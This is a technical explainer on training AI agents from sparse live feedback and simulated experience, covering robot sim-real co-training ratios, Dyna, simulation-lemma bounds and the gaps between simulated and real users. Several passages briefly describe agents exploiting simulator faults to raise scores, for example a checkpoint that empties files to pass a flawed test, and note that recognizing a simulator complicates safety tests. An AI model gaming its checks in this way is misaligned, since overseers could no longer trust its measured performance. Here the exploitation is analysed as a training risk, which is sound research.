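As agents take on longer tasks, users will judge them less often. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer's users to check on background work every few hours or less often, and to judge a complete result instead of a single edit. They call this feedback less frequent but crisper. The longer wait for feedback will also slow the loop, and Cassano expects Cursor will eventually have to lengthen its cycle again.

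A late reward makes it harder to tell which actions led to it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. If an agent makes hundreds of tool calls and one fails, the failure hardly affects the final score. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor dealt with such errors by inserting a short hint at the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model more likely to choose a valid tool. Training then moves the choices the model makes without the hint toward those it makes with it, at that turn only.

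The other difficulty is that users give feedback on only one attempt. In simulation, an agent can try the same task 16 or even 128 times, and GRPO reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The research firm SemiAnalysis explains that a group gives no training signal if all its attempts earn the same reward. A single live attempt always equals its own average, so GRPO cannot learn from it. Other methods can, but without an estimate of the task's usual score, they can't distinguish a 0.6 that is poor for an easy task from a 0.6 that is excellent for a hard one.

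Tan and colleagues look for a way around this in their November 2026 paper. Their testbed has 1,800 research tasks and 2,000 office tasks, which an agent meets one after another. It gets one attempt at each, followed by one score between 0 and 1 and one written comment. Their method, Self-Rewarded Exploration, gets more out of that feedback in four steps:

1. Before the agent starts, the software saves a copy of the files and other starting conditions.
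2. After the user has responded, the agent makes seven more attempts in separate copies of that starting point. The user never sees them.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the task, the live attempt and the feedback, and writes a list of grading criteria. It then grades the seven attempts against this list.
4. Training compares the seven attempts with each other and adjusts the weights.

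The comparison excludes the live attempt because the model tends to grade more generously than the user does. In 54 sampled tasks, the live attempt was clearly better than average when the same strict grader scored every attempt. Mixing the user's score with the model's own grades would have made 29 of those live attempts look worse than average, so training would have discouraged good work.

Extra attempts help only if the model can distinguish good ones from bad. Suppose its grades are off by a constant amount, which cancels out when attempts are compared, plus an error of at most ε. The attempt with the highest grade is then at most 2ε worse than the best one. So extra attempts improve the result whenever the best of them beats a single attempt by more than 2ε on average. On 100 sampled research tasks, a typical attempt scored about 30 out of 100 and the best of seven about 60. Picking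 by the model's own grades yielded 50 points with the user's feedback and 44 without it.

Training on the extra attempts also produced a better agent. The table shows scores for Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small open model, on 200 new tasks of each type.

| Method | Research tasks | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 21.3 | 40.2 |
| Retrieving successful past cases, weights frozen | 24.9 | 45.6 |
| Reinforcement learning from the live attempts alone | 37.0 | 44.5 |
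| Self-Rewarded Exploration | 41.2 | 46.8 |

The new method did best on both, but on office tasks it beat retrieving past cases by little more than a point. It took 24 hours to train, compared with 18 for learning from the live attempts alone on the same eight processors.

The agent also coped with bad feedback. After a short training run in which 80% of the comments were likely to be misleading, it scored 29.0 on the research tasks, compared with 28.2 for a version that used no feedback. This is limited evidence of robustness, because the researchers corrupted only the comments and left the numerical scores accurate. The "user" was also a larger language model with a hidden list of criteria, which made it far more consistent than most people.

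Written comments matter because a single number leaves out much of what a user reveals. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems*, make this argument about recommendations, where a series of rejections can show what someone is looking for. Their agent draws one general rule from each session, then repeats the original decision with and without the rule. It keeps the rule only if the rule helps it reach the right item sooner, and it trains the rules it keeps into its weights. A model simulated the user in this study too.

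Both methods require a situation that can be repeated. CodeBot can restore a folder of files and try again if the customer allows it to keep a copy, but it cannot unsend an email. A robot that has dropped a parcel can usually make its seven further attempts only in a simulator.

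## Mixing simulated with real experience

In a simulator, a robot arm can drop the same parcel ten thousand times overnight without breaking anything. Engineers can run hundreds of copies of the simulator at once and reset them instantly. But a simulated parcel slides and bends a little differently from a real one. Real experience is accurate but slow to collect, and mistakes can damage goods or hurt people.

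*Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the time needed to produce real and simulated demonstrations for a robot arm that learns to open a drawer. Collecting 200 real demonstrations, in which a person steers the arm, takes about two working days. Building the simulator, which serves four tasks, takes about one working day. Software generates 1,000 simulated demonstrations in 1.5 hours on one graphics card, with nobody present.

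Many developers train on simulated experience first and real experience afterwards, as Cursor does with Composer. Co-training means training one policy on both at the same time. Its main setting is the mixing ratio, the probability that a training example comes from simulation.

### Dyna: learning from real and imagined steps

The idea goes back to Dyna, an algorithm that the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced around 1990. A Dyna agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. It also keeps a world model, a simulator learned from data that predicts what follows an action. The agent repeats four steps:

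1. **Act.** It takes action a in situation s and observes the reward r and the next situation s′.
2. **Learn from the real step.** It moves Q(s, a) a little toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the value of the best next action. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.
3. **Update the model.** It records that a in s led to r and s′.
4. **Learn from imagined steps.** It picks n situations and actions from its past, uses the model to predict what would follow, and repeats the update from step 2 on each prediction.

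Suppose a delivery robot finds a parcel at the end of a long corridor. On that visit, step 2 raises the value of only the last move before the parcel. The imagined steps then raise the values of earlier moves along the corridor, so the robot learns the route without driving it again. If n is 9, nine out of ten updates use imagined steps, so the mixing ratio is 0.9.

Dyna learns its model only from the agent's real experience, so the model reduces the number of real steps the agent needs but adds no new information. Engineers also build what they know about friction and gravity into a physics simulator. In both cases, every simulated step used for training carries the simulator's errors into the policy.

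*WorldSample* (2026) applies a similar loop to real robots. Its world model generates variations on movements the robot has made, which keeps the variations physically plausible, and a reward model scores them. The system keeps retraining the world model on new real attempts, while a separate control limits how much synthetic data enters the policy's training.

### The co-training loss

Most co-training experiments use imitation. The training data are demonstrations, and the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is high when the policy gives a low probability to the action in the demonstration. With θ for the policy's weights and α for the mixing ratio, the co-training loss is

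L(θ) = α L_sim(θ) + (1 − α) L_real(θ),

where L_sim and L_real are the average losses on simulated and real examples. In practice, the training software draws each example from the simulated set with probability α and from the real set otherwise.

With 10,000 simulated examples, 100 real ones and α = 0.9, each real example has a 0.1/100 = 0.001 chance of being drawn next, and each simulated example has a 0.9/10,000 = 0.00009 chance. The software therefore draws each real example about 11 times as often as each simulated one. Pooling the two sets gives every example the same chance, which makes α equal to 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99.

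In a batch of 256 examples, about 26 are real at α = 0.9, compared with only two or three with pooling. At α = 0.5, half the batch is real, and each real example comes up 100 times as often as each simulated one. The policy may then memorize the 100 real demonstrations instead of learning the skill.

### Results on real robots

*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this recipe on a Panda robot arm in a kitchen and a GR-1 humanoid at a table. Shi and colleagues used a Panda arm to train two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied why co-training works and how to choose the ratio. The table gives average success rates on the real robots.

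| Experiment | Real and simulated demonstrations per task | α | Real data only | Co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddukuri and colleagues, Panda: moving objects to a sink or cabinet, closing a door | 50 and 10,000 | – | 31% | 81% |
| Maddukuri and colleagues, GR-1: moving a cup, shelving milk, pouring | 20 and 1,000 | 0.99 best for the cup | 60% | 85% |
| Shi and colleagues, OpenVLA: placing objects, pushing cubes, opening and closing a drawer | 20–50 and 1,000 | 0.5 | 9% | 40% |
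| Shi and colleagues, π0.5: the same four tasks | 20–50 and 1,000 | 0.5–0.98 | 27% | 46% |
| Lei and colleagues: fitting a nut, putting a mug away, hanging a mug | 50 and about 3,000 | 0.7, 0.9 and 0.984 | 28% | 39% (average over the three ratios) |

Maddukuri and colleagues used two kinds of simulated data. They built "digital cousins" of the real tasks, with the same goals and types of object but different shapes and textures. They also added tens of thousands of existing demonstrations of other kitchen and tabletop tasks. The existing demonstrations alone raised average success by roughly 30 points.

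Across all six tasks, the full mix raised average success from 45.3% to 83.2%. Much of this gain came from one task, closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% with real data alone to 100% with co-training. Without that task, the average gain falls from 38 points to about 27, which is still large.

Simulation helped especially with situations missing from the real demonstrations. When the researchers gave the humanoid unfamiliar objects instead of the usual cup, it succeeded 10% of the time with real data alone and 80% with digital cousins added. The simulated camera had to be in roughly the right place. Success at moving the cup fell from 95% to 70% with the default camera view.

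The ratio of simulated to real data also mattered. On the cup task, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, α = 0.99 worked best and an even split did worse. Raising α to 0.995 and 0.999 cut success from 95% to as low as 60%, because the policy then trained on very little real data.

Simulated data does not always help, though. Shi and colleagues' π0.5 model placed objects successfully 71.9% of the time after training on real data alone, and 68.8% of the time after co-training with simulated data. The difference is well within the noise, but the lack of a clear gain suggests that a policy already good at a task has little to gain from simulated data.

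Adding real data does not always help either. *Zero-HLM* (2026), which trains humanoids to walk and handle objects, combined 100 real demonstrations with 400 or 800 simulated ones. Success on one task was 45% with 400 simulated demonstrations and 55% with 800, but a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone did better than either mix. The cause may be the remaining difference in appearance between the real and simulated demonstrations.

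Other recent results favor a high share of simulation. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), increasing the ratio of simulated to real examples from 1:1 to 5:1 raised one model's success rate on a hard task from 0.5 to 0.7. A weaker model scored zero on the two hardest tasks at every ratio. In *HyperSim* (2026), Dong, Luo and colleagues set α just below 1 for a robot that moves objects between deep bins. The robot's success rate rose from 75% with simulation alone to 95% with a few dozen real demonstrations added, a difference of four trials out of 20.

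*TUCO* (2026) shows that the choice of simulated demonstrations matters as well as their share of the data. Selecting demonstrations that help on the real task and complement the existing real data worked better than taking the same number at random. Without this selection, a large simulated set can consist mostly of near-copies or tricks that work only in the simulator.

### Practicing in simulation without losing touch with reality

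Imitation uses a simulator only as a source of recorded examples. Shi and colleagues' method, RL-Co, also lets the policy practice there. In the first stage, the policy imitates a mix of real and simulated demonstrations. In the second, it learns from rewards in the simulator while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations. The loss for this stage is

L = L_RL + λ L_real,

where L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss and λ sets how strongly the real demonstrations hold the policy in place.

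RL-Co raised average success from 40% to 64% for OpenVLA and from 46% to 66% for π0.5. On the drawer-opening task, π0.5 went from 10% to 65%. Better simulated examples alone do not seem to explain the gain, because success reached 20% when π0.5 only imitated data from a trained policy, with about as much simulated data as RL-Co used.

The real demonstrations were essential. On the object-placing task, π0.5 succeeded in 81.3% of attempts with real data in both stages, but in only 6.3% without real data in either. Shi and colleagues tested one trained checkpoint per method, with just 20 attempts at each drawer task, so another training run might well give different figures. The large gains on opening the drawer are more convincing than the small differences between settings.

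### Why co-training works, and how to choose the ratio

A robot's policy first turns what the camera sees into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and then chooses a movement from those numbers. Lei and colleagues describe three ways in which co-training can affect this representation:

- Simulated and real mugs produce very different numbers. The policy then learns two separate skills, and practice on simulated mugs doesn't help with real ones.
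- They produce the same numbers. The policy then cannot adapt when the real mug is heavier, and may use the movement that worked in simulation.
- They produce similar but distinguishable numbers. The policy can transfer the general skill and still adjust it to the real mug.

In most of their experiments, policies succeeded more often when the two sets of numbers were closer, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. A small classifier could still tell simulated from real examples almost perfectly. The exception was when the researchers changed objects' weight, friction and size but not their appearance. Policies could then succeed less often when the two sets were closer, as one would expect if the policy mistook one environment for the other. Recognizing a simulator therefore helps a robot here, though it can cause trouble in safety tests.

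The mixing ratio affects both how closely the policy's representations of simulated and real data match and how much weight each kind of example gets. Changing the ratio cannot fix a policy whose representations are badly matched. In a small artificial problem, the match explained about half of the variation in error, and the ratio's direct effect explained about a fifth.

Lei and colleagues propose a range in which to look for the ratio. With N real and M simulated examples, and M more than five times N, they recommend trying α between

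1 − √(N/M) and M/(N + M).

The upper end of the range for α is simple pooling, where every example counts equally. With 100 real and 10,000 simulated examples, α ranges from 0.90 to 0.99. At 0.90, each real example counts about 11 times as much as each simulated one. If the simulator differs greatly from reality, they advise a lower α, which gives real data more weight.

This is a useful starting point, but other results fit it only roughly. For the humanoid's cup task it gives 0.86 to 0.98, just below the 0.99 that worked best. For π0.5's object-placing task it gives 0.78 to 0.95, while Shi and colleagues used 0.5. The range came from theory and from tests that used a second simulator in place of reality.

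Lei and colleagues' tests on a real robot are too small to establish how α affects success. With ordinary co-training, the robot fitted the nut in 17 of 30 attempts at α = 0.984, 11 of 30 at 0.9 and 16 of 30 at 0.7. If the true success rate were 50%, the rate measured over 30 attempts would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so chance could easily explain these differences.

The improved method labels each example as simulated or real while making the rest of the representation more similar across the two. Averaged over all tasks and ratios, it succeeded in 54% of attempts, compared with 39% for ordinary co-training. Taking the best ratio for each task raises the figures to 70% and 51%, but both are inflated because the best ratio was chosen using the test results.

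### Learning online from both at once

These experiments mostly train on a fixed set of real demonstrations, whereas a deployed agent keeps collecting new experience. It therefore has to set both the share of new experience that it collects from reality and the share of its training that uses real experience.

*Sim and Real*, an early paper by Di Castro Shashua, Di Castro and Mannor (2021), gives each environment its own replay buffer, a store of past steps for later training. At each turn, the agent acts in the real environment with probability q and otherwise in the simulator, then saves the step in the matching buffer. It then draws a training batch from the real buffer with a separate probability β, and otherwise from the simulated one. The α in the co-training loss corresponds to 1 − β.

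The test task was to push an object across a table. The "real" environment was a second simulator with different friction, so the experiment didn't test the effects of cameras or worn joints. An agent trained only in the first simulator failed in the second. One trained only in the "real" environment needed about 20,000 episodes to reach 90% success. An agent trained in both, with q = 0.1 and β = 0.5, reached high success rates after about 10,000 "real" episodes.

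The agent failed when real experience made up 0.1 of both the data collected (q) and the data used in training (β). It did best with q = 0.1 and β = 0.7, where training uses each real step 21 times as often as each simulated step (0.7/0.1 = 7 compared with 0.3/0.9 = 1/3). Performance got worse again at β = 0.9. Real experience should therefore make up a larger share of training than of collection, but not too large a share.

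The paper also found that training in the simulator until the agent succeeded 70% of the time, and then mixing in real experience, took less experience than mixing the two from the start. Switching entirely to real experience at 70% took many more real episodes than mixing.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-and-Real Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation*, found that the best starting point for mixing was a policy with only moderate success in simulation. They trained one real and three simulated arms to pick up cubes by suction, repeatedly pulling the arms' network weights toward each other. A policy that succeeded in 50% of simulated attempts learned fastest on the real arm, reaching 80% success after about 140 steps. Policies that started at 30%, 70% or 90% did worse.

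They say this is because a policy close to the best one for the simulator has further to move to reach a good compromise with reality. Using more simulated arms also helped; with only one, the real arm needed about 260 steps. But this was one simple task, and Di Castro Shashua and colleagues had got good results from a 70% start.

Later work on real robots offers another explanation. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs in which an arm had to lift a cube, a four-legged robot had to follow joystick commands and a small race car had to park at speed. The runs showed that a policy trained in simulation can lose what it has learned if training simply continues on the real robot.

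The problem starts in the critic, a second network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. It learned to make these estimates in the simulator, so some of them are too high on the real robot. Training makes the overrated actions more likely, which takes the robot into situations that the critic's earlier training covered even less, and the critic's errors grow.

The remedy from As and colleagues is to keep simulated experience in the replay buffer, use small steps for the policy, and update the critic several times before each change to the policy. If every update leaves a fraction ρ of the critic's error, M updates leave ρᴹ. With ρ = 0.9, one update leaves 90% of the error and 20 updates leave about 12%, so the next policy change is based on much better estimates.

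Strong simulation-trained policies improved steadily on all three robots with this recipe. The problem that Liu and colleagues saw may therefore come more from changing a good policy before its value estimates are accurate than from starting with one. This is a guess, because the two experiments used different algorithms.

Some systems use a fixed mix of real and simulated data. *SimLauncher* (2025) fills half of each training batch with the robot's live experience, a quarter with real demonstrations and a quarter with simulated ones, so α is 0.25. This is much lower than in the imitation experiments, but here the robot constantly produces new real data.

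### Simulated experience for software agents

Coding agents practice in copies of software projects that include the files, the right versions of the libraries and the tests. When CodeBot edits a file in one of these copies, the tests pass or fail just as they would on a customer's machine. But building and maintaining thousands of these copies takes a lot of engineering.

A language model can instead simulate the environment. The agent writes a command, and the model writes what the computer might have replied. According to *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026), this avoids the expense of collecting authentic experience from real environments, but the simulated experience may be full of invented results. As a compromise, the paper has a language model write the tool calls and their results but requires each sequence to end in a real code repository, so at least the final state is correct.

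The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difference in scale. BAGEL and OS-Genesis, datasets collected by having agents interact with environments step by step, contain 260 and 1,000 examples. ToolACE, in which a model simulated the interactions, has 180,000. These datasets cover different kinds of work, so cost is probably not the only reason for the gap.

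A model that simulates the environment can give inconsistent results. If the same search returns a result in one attempt and an error in another, a method that compares attempts, like GRPO, rewards luck. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) addresses this by recording every simulated tool call and reusing the earlier answer when an equivalent call comes up. With 16 attempts of about ten calls each, the record has at most about 160 entries, few enough for the simulating model to read in full each time.

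*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) warns that when agents generate an environment piece by piece, an error in one component can cause errors in the next.

The closest equivalent of Dyna for language-model agents is DreamGym, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, built for agents that use websites and tools. Real websites make poor training grounds, since they change without notice and some actions, like deleting an item, are hard to undo. DreamGym replaces them in four steps:

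1. A language model learns from recorded interactions to predict what follows an action. It works with short text descriptions, such as a list of the products on a page, and leaves out the page's code.
2. The agent acts. The model reads the task, the history so far and a few similar past experiences, reasons about the action's effect, and writes the next state and the reward.
3. The new experience goes into a replay buffer, which started out with real data, so the model's examples keep up with the agent's changing behavior.
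4. The model writes harder variations of tasks on which the agent has mixed results.

Agents trained only on this synthetic experience matched agents trained in the test environments with GRPO and PPO, another standard reinforcement learning method. On WebArena, a set of working copies of websites that is awkward to use for reinforcement learning, DreamGym beat the other methods by more than 30%. Agents trained first on synthetic and then on real experience did over 40% better than agents trained from scratch in the real environment, and used less than 10% as much real data.

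These savings are impressive, but the "real" experience came from a benchmark with fixed tasks and no live customers. DreamGym's agents also trained on synthetic experience first and then on real experience, so the result doesn't show which mixing ratio is best. To choose a ratio, CodeBot's developers would have to rely mainly on the robot experiments and run their own.

It may also matter whether simulated and real data are mixed or used in sequence. In one of Lei and colleagues' comparisons, which used a second simulator as the target, co-training beat simulation followed by fine-tuning on all three tasks. The success rates were 92.5% against 77% for fitting the nut, and 49.5% against 21.5% for putting the mug away. The gap was small for hanging the mug. The same comparison would be worth running on software agents.

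### Setting and revisiting the ratio

No single ratio has worked best everywhere, so a team has to find its own. The following procedure combines the robot results with some ordinary precautions.

1. **Reserve a set of real tests.** Training must never use them, and success in the simulator cannot replace them.
2. **Train two reference policies,** one on real data alone and one on simulated data alone. If a mix can't beat both, there is no reason to use it.
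3. **Calculate the search range** from 1 − √(N/M) to M/(N + M), if there are more than five times as many simulated as real examples.
4. **Try three or four values in the range and one just above it.** Try lower values as well if the simulator looks or behaves very differently from reality.
5. **Run enough real trials to tell the candidates apart.** Thirty are too few to detect a difference of 10 points. Use fresh trials to measure the winner's success rate.
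6. **Check what the simulated share contains.** Remove near-duplicates and add situations that the real data lacks.
7. **For an agent that learns online, set collection and training separately.** Start with a larger share of real experience in training than in collection.
8. **Repeat the search** when the amount of real data has grown substantially, when the simulator changes, or when real results fall while simulated ones hold steady.

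The last step matters most for a deployed agent, because the range moves as real data comes in. With 10,000 simulated examples, the range changes as follows:

| Real examples | Suggested range for α |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90–0.99 |
| 400 | 0.80–0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.91 |

If a team sets α to 0.95 at release and never changes it, then by the time it has 1,000 real examples, each one will get about half the weight of a simulated example.

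Regular real runs are useful even when the ratio of simulated to real experience stays the same. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (2025) proposes using synthetic experience mainly to test an agent's skills in rare and hostile situations, and periodically using real runs to recalibrate the checks that decide which skills to keep. Without this recalibration, a skill might pass because of a quirk in the simulator.

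If CodeBot's developers train it with a method that needs on-policy data, sessions with earlier checkpoints no longer count as fresh real examples. N then drops back toward zero with every release, so the developers would have to set the ratio by how many sessions the current checkpoint can collect before the next release, regardless of how many the company has stored.

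## When the simulator is wrong

Whatever the ratio of simulated to real data, a simulator's small errors add up over long tasks, and training can teach the agent to exploit the errors that raise its score. A simulator that was accurate at release can also become inaccurate later, because the world has changed or because engineers have retrained it on data the agent itself produced.

### Small errors over long tasks

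Suppose a simulator gets each step right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. It gets ten steps in a row right 82% of the time, but a hundred in a row only 13% of the time. After the first wrong step, the agent is practicing in a situation that would not have come up in reality. If CodeBot's simulator wrongly reports that a file exists, whatever CodeBot learns from working on that file may be useless.

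The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, limits how far such errors can distort a policy's value, the total future reward it can expect. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it with its constants. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε_R is the largest error in the simulator's predicted reward. To get ε_T, add up the differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next situation, and take the largest such total. Putting 2% of the probability on the wrong outcome gives ε_T = 0.04, because one outcome loses 0.02 and another gains it. If V is the policy's value in reality and V̂ its value in the simulator, then

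|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, as in Dyna, so the agent effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The effect of errors in the reward grows in proportion to that horizon, while the effect of errors in predicting the next situation grows with its square.

Over long horizons the bound becomes useless. It counts the misplaced 2% afresh at every step until more than all of the probability is in the wrong place. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and simulated futures still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which here is 0.98ᵗ. This gives a tighter bound:

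|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The table compares the two for a simulator with perfect rewards and ε_T = 0.04.

| γ | Highest possible value | Original bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 66 |

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the new bound, so no general bound can be lower. In the real environment, the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the simulator, it has a 2% chance at each step of entering a state with no reward and no way out.

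Both bounds compare one policy in two environments. If developers deploy the best policy they can find in the simulator, it can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may undervalue the best real policy and overvalue the one they chose. With γ = 0.9 the limit is then about 3 out of 10, and with γ = 0.99 there is no useful guarantee. These are worst cases, and most simulators will do better, but training tends to favor policies that the simulator overvalues.

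### Training finds the errors that pay

Suppose CodeBot's developers have 100 checkpoints that all solve 60% of real tasks. They score each one in a simulator whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. On average, the highest of the 100 scores is about 2.5 standard deviations, or 10 points, too high, so the top-scoring checkpoint appears to solve about 70% of tasks although it is no better than the rest.

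A second run with fresh random conditions will show whether the winning checkpoint was merely lucky, but it won't help if the simulator is at fault. If one simulated test passes whenever a file is empty, a checkpoint that empties files will score well every time. Reinforcement learning selects for high simulator scores at every update, so it can find faults that a comparison of 100 finished checkpoints would miss.

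*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) shows how a Dyna agent can learn from simulated states that don't exist in its environment. The paper's example, BorderWorld, is a grid surrounded by a wall, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. A neural network learns from the agent's steps that moving west usually shifts the agent one square to the left. When the agent is next to the west wall, the network may apply the same rule and predict a position inside the wall.

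Dyna then adjusts the value of a move toward the value of the square it leads to. The agent has never been inside the wall, so that square still has its starting value. Suppose that value is 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent is five moves from the goal. The best real move is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, while walking into the wall appears to be worth 0.9. The agent therefore prefers the wall, and it can never enter that square to get the real experience that would correct the square's value.

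The paper calls these hallucinated values. Its remedy is to run the world model backward from a real situation to generate situations that might have come before it, then update their values toward the value of the real one. In BorderWorld and three standard test problems, this version of Dyna coped with an imperfect model, while the existing versions did not. The drawback for an agent that keeps learning is that a backward model goes out of date when the policy changes, because what probably came before a situation depends on how the agent behaves. The researchers avoided this by collecting the model's data with a fixed policy.

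### When simulated practice is worse than none

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, tested a popular modern form of Dyna called Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO). By default, 95% of its training data comes from a learned world model. Without this simulated data, MBPO reduces to a standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), so comparing the two shows the effect of the simulated data. A physics engine served as the real world.

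On six tasks from the OpenAI Gym collection, MBPO matched or beat SAC. On six of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine, MBPO never outperformed a policy with random weights, although SAC learned all six. A second Dyna-style algorithm failed on the same six tasks, and it too worked once the researchers removed its simulated data. On one of these tasks, making a humanoid stand up, even a small share of simulated data severely reduced performance.

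Model error partly caused MBPO's failures. The researchers measured the distance between predicted and true outcomes as a percentage of the size of the true outcome. This error settled well below 25% on all the Gym tasks. It settled above 25% on the six tasks where MBPO failed, and above 100% on the one-legged hopper tasks among them. But when the researchers replaced the learned model with a perfect one, MBPO still learned no faster than SAC on four of six tasks. MBPO also makes 20 training updates per real step, compared with one for SAC, and reusing data this heavily can leave a network less able to learn.

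*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) closed most of the gap, which the same team's 2024 paper had concluded was fundamental and could not be closed by modern techniques. It traced the failures to two ordinary design choices. First, MBPO's world model predicts the next situation and the reward together, and training reduces their combined squared error. An error of 5 in a joint's speed adds 25 to that total, while predicting zero for a true reward of 0.8 adds only 0.64. Training therefore concentrated on the speeds and left the predicted rewards near zero. Second, the model predicted the change from one situation to the next instead of the next situation itself, which made its predictions much less certain on these tasks.

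Putting both quantities on a common scale and predicting the next situation directly let MBPO outperform SAC on five of the seven tasks where MBPO had failed. Neither change was enough alone. (The later paper counts seven tasks where MBPO originally failed, one more than the earlier paper.) MBPO still failed on the hopper tasks, on one of them apparently because a contact sensor's readings jump suddenly.

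This is good news for Dyna, but less so for teams that use a benchmark to judge whether simulated data helps, because the Gym tasks hid faults that had been there all along. The failures also show that a simulator's errors can understate how well an agent will do, as well as overstate it. Here they made everything look worthless, so the agent had no reason to try anything new.

### Simulators that age, and simulators that learn from their own agent

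A simulator can go out of date when a website changes its layout, a robot's joints wear, or a new version of a library behaves differently from the one in the simulated project. It can also become less reliable as the agent learns. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second form of the simulation lemma, which uses the simulator's error on the situations in its training data instead of the worst error anywhere. That bound has an extra term that grows as the agent's policy moves away from the policy that collected the data. A simulator built from January's CodeBot sessions is therefore less trustworthy for July's CodeBot, even if the simulated software has not changed.

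Retraining the simulator on recent logs can leave some of its errors in place, because the agent's choices determine what those logs contain. Imagine a delivery robot that can take either of two corridors. Corridor A takes 40 seconds. Corridor B used to take 60 seconds because of building work and now takes 20, but the simulator still predicts 60, so the robot always chooses A. After a thousand trips, the engineers retrain the simulator on the logs. Its average error on the logs is now tiny because they only include trips through A, but its prediction for B is still 40 seconds too high, and the robot still takes the slower route.

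A model that learns only from the outcomes of its own choices can predict those outcomes accurately and still be wrong about the actions that would reach the goal. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) traces this problem to 1979 work on adaptive control.

The loop corrects optimistic errors more readily than pessimistic ones. If the simulator had predicted 10 seconds for corridor B, the robot would have tried it, and the next retraining would have corrected the prediction. An overly pessimistic prediction keeps the robot from collecting the data that would correct it. In BorderWorld, however, an optimistic error persists because it concerns a place the agent can never visit.

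Software agents could fall into the same loop through their users. Developers who give up on CodeBot after one bad answer leave very short session logs. A simulated user trained on CodeBot's logs will mostly imitate the developers who stayed, so later versions of CodeBot would get little practice with developers who give up quickly.

### How simulated users differ from people

Cursor trains on live use partly because, in its experience, the user is harder to simulate than the computer. Jackson and colleagues consider research on simulating users promising but say that simulated users inevitably introduce modeling error. Researchers have since measured that error, though mostly in customer service.

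The benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents, normally with a language model playing the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful one.

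The simulated customers were too cooperative. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return. When the agent made mistakes, people complained, while the simulated customers politely tried another approach. An agent trained with customers like these gets little practice in asking for missing details or calming someone down.

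The models were also poor judges. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%. The benchmark's automatic reward, which checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, was hardly better. People considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Training on this reward would often reinforce the wrong conversations.

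More capable models were not reliably better at playing the customer. The best of the 31 models scored 76.0 out of 100 for overall resemblance to people, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. In a trial on 50 tasks, a prompt that used the study's findings to describe how people behave brought some of GPT-5-mini's habits closer to people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

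The people in this study were paid to act out written instructions, so real customers with their own money at stake may differ even more from the simulated ones. The study used one main agent, and most participants were English speakers in the United States. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the retail tasks. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. The simulated users were least accurate at representing speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an agent tuned on them may serve those groups worse without this showing in its average score.

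There is little evidence so far on whether an agent becomes dependent on the particular simulated user it trains with. In an exploratory test, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained one agent with a small simulated user and another with a larger one. Halfway through training, each agent did better than the other with the simulated user it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. The advantage had disappeared by the end of training, and the differences were within the noise throughout.

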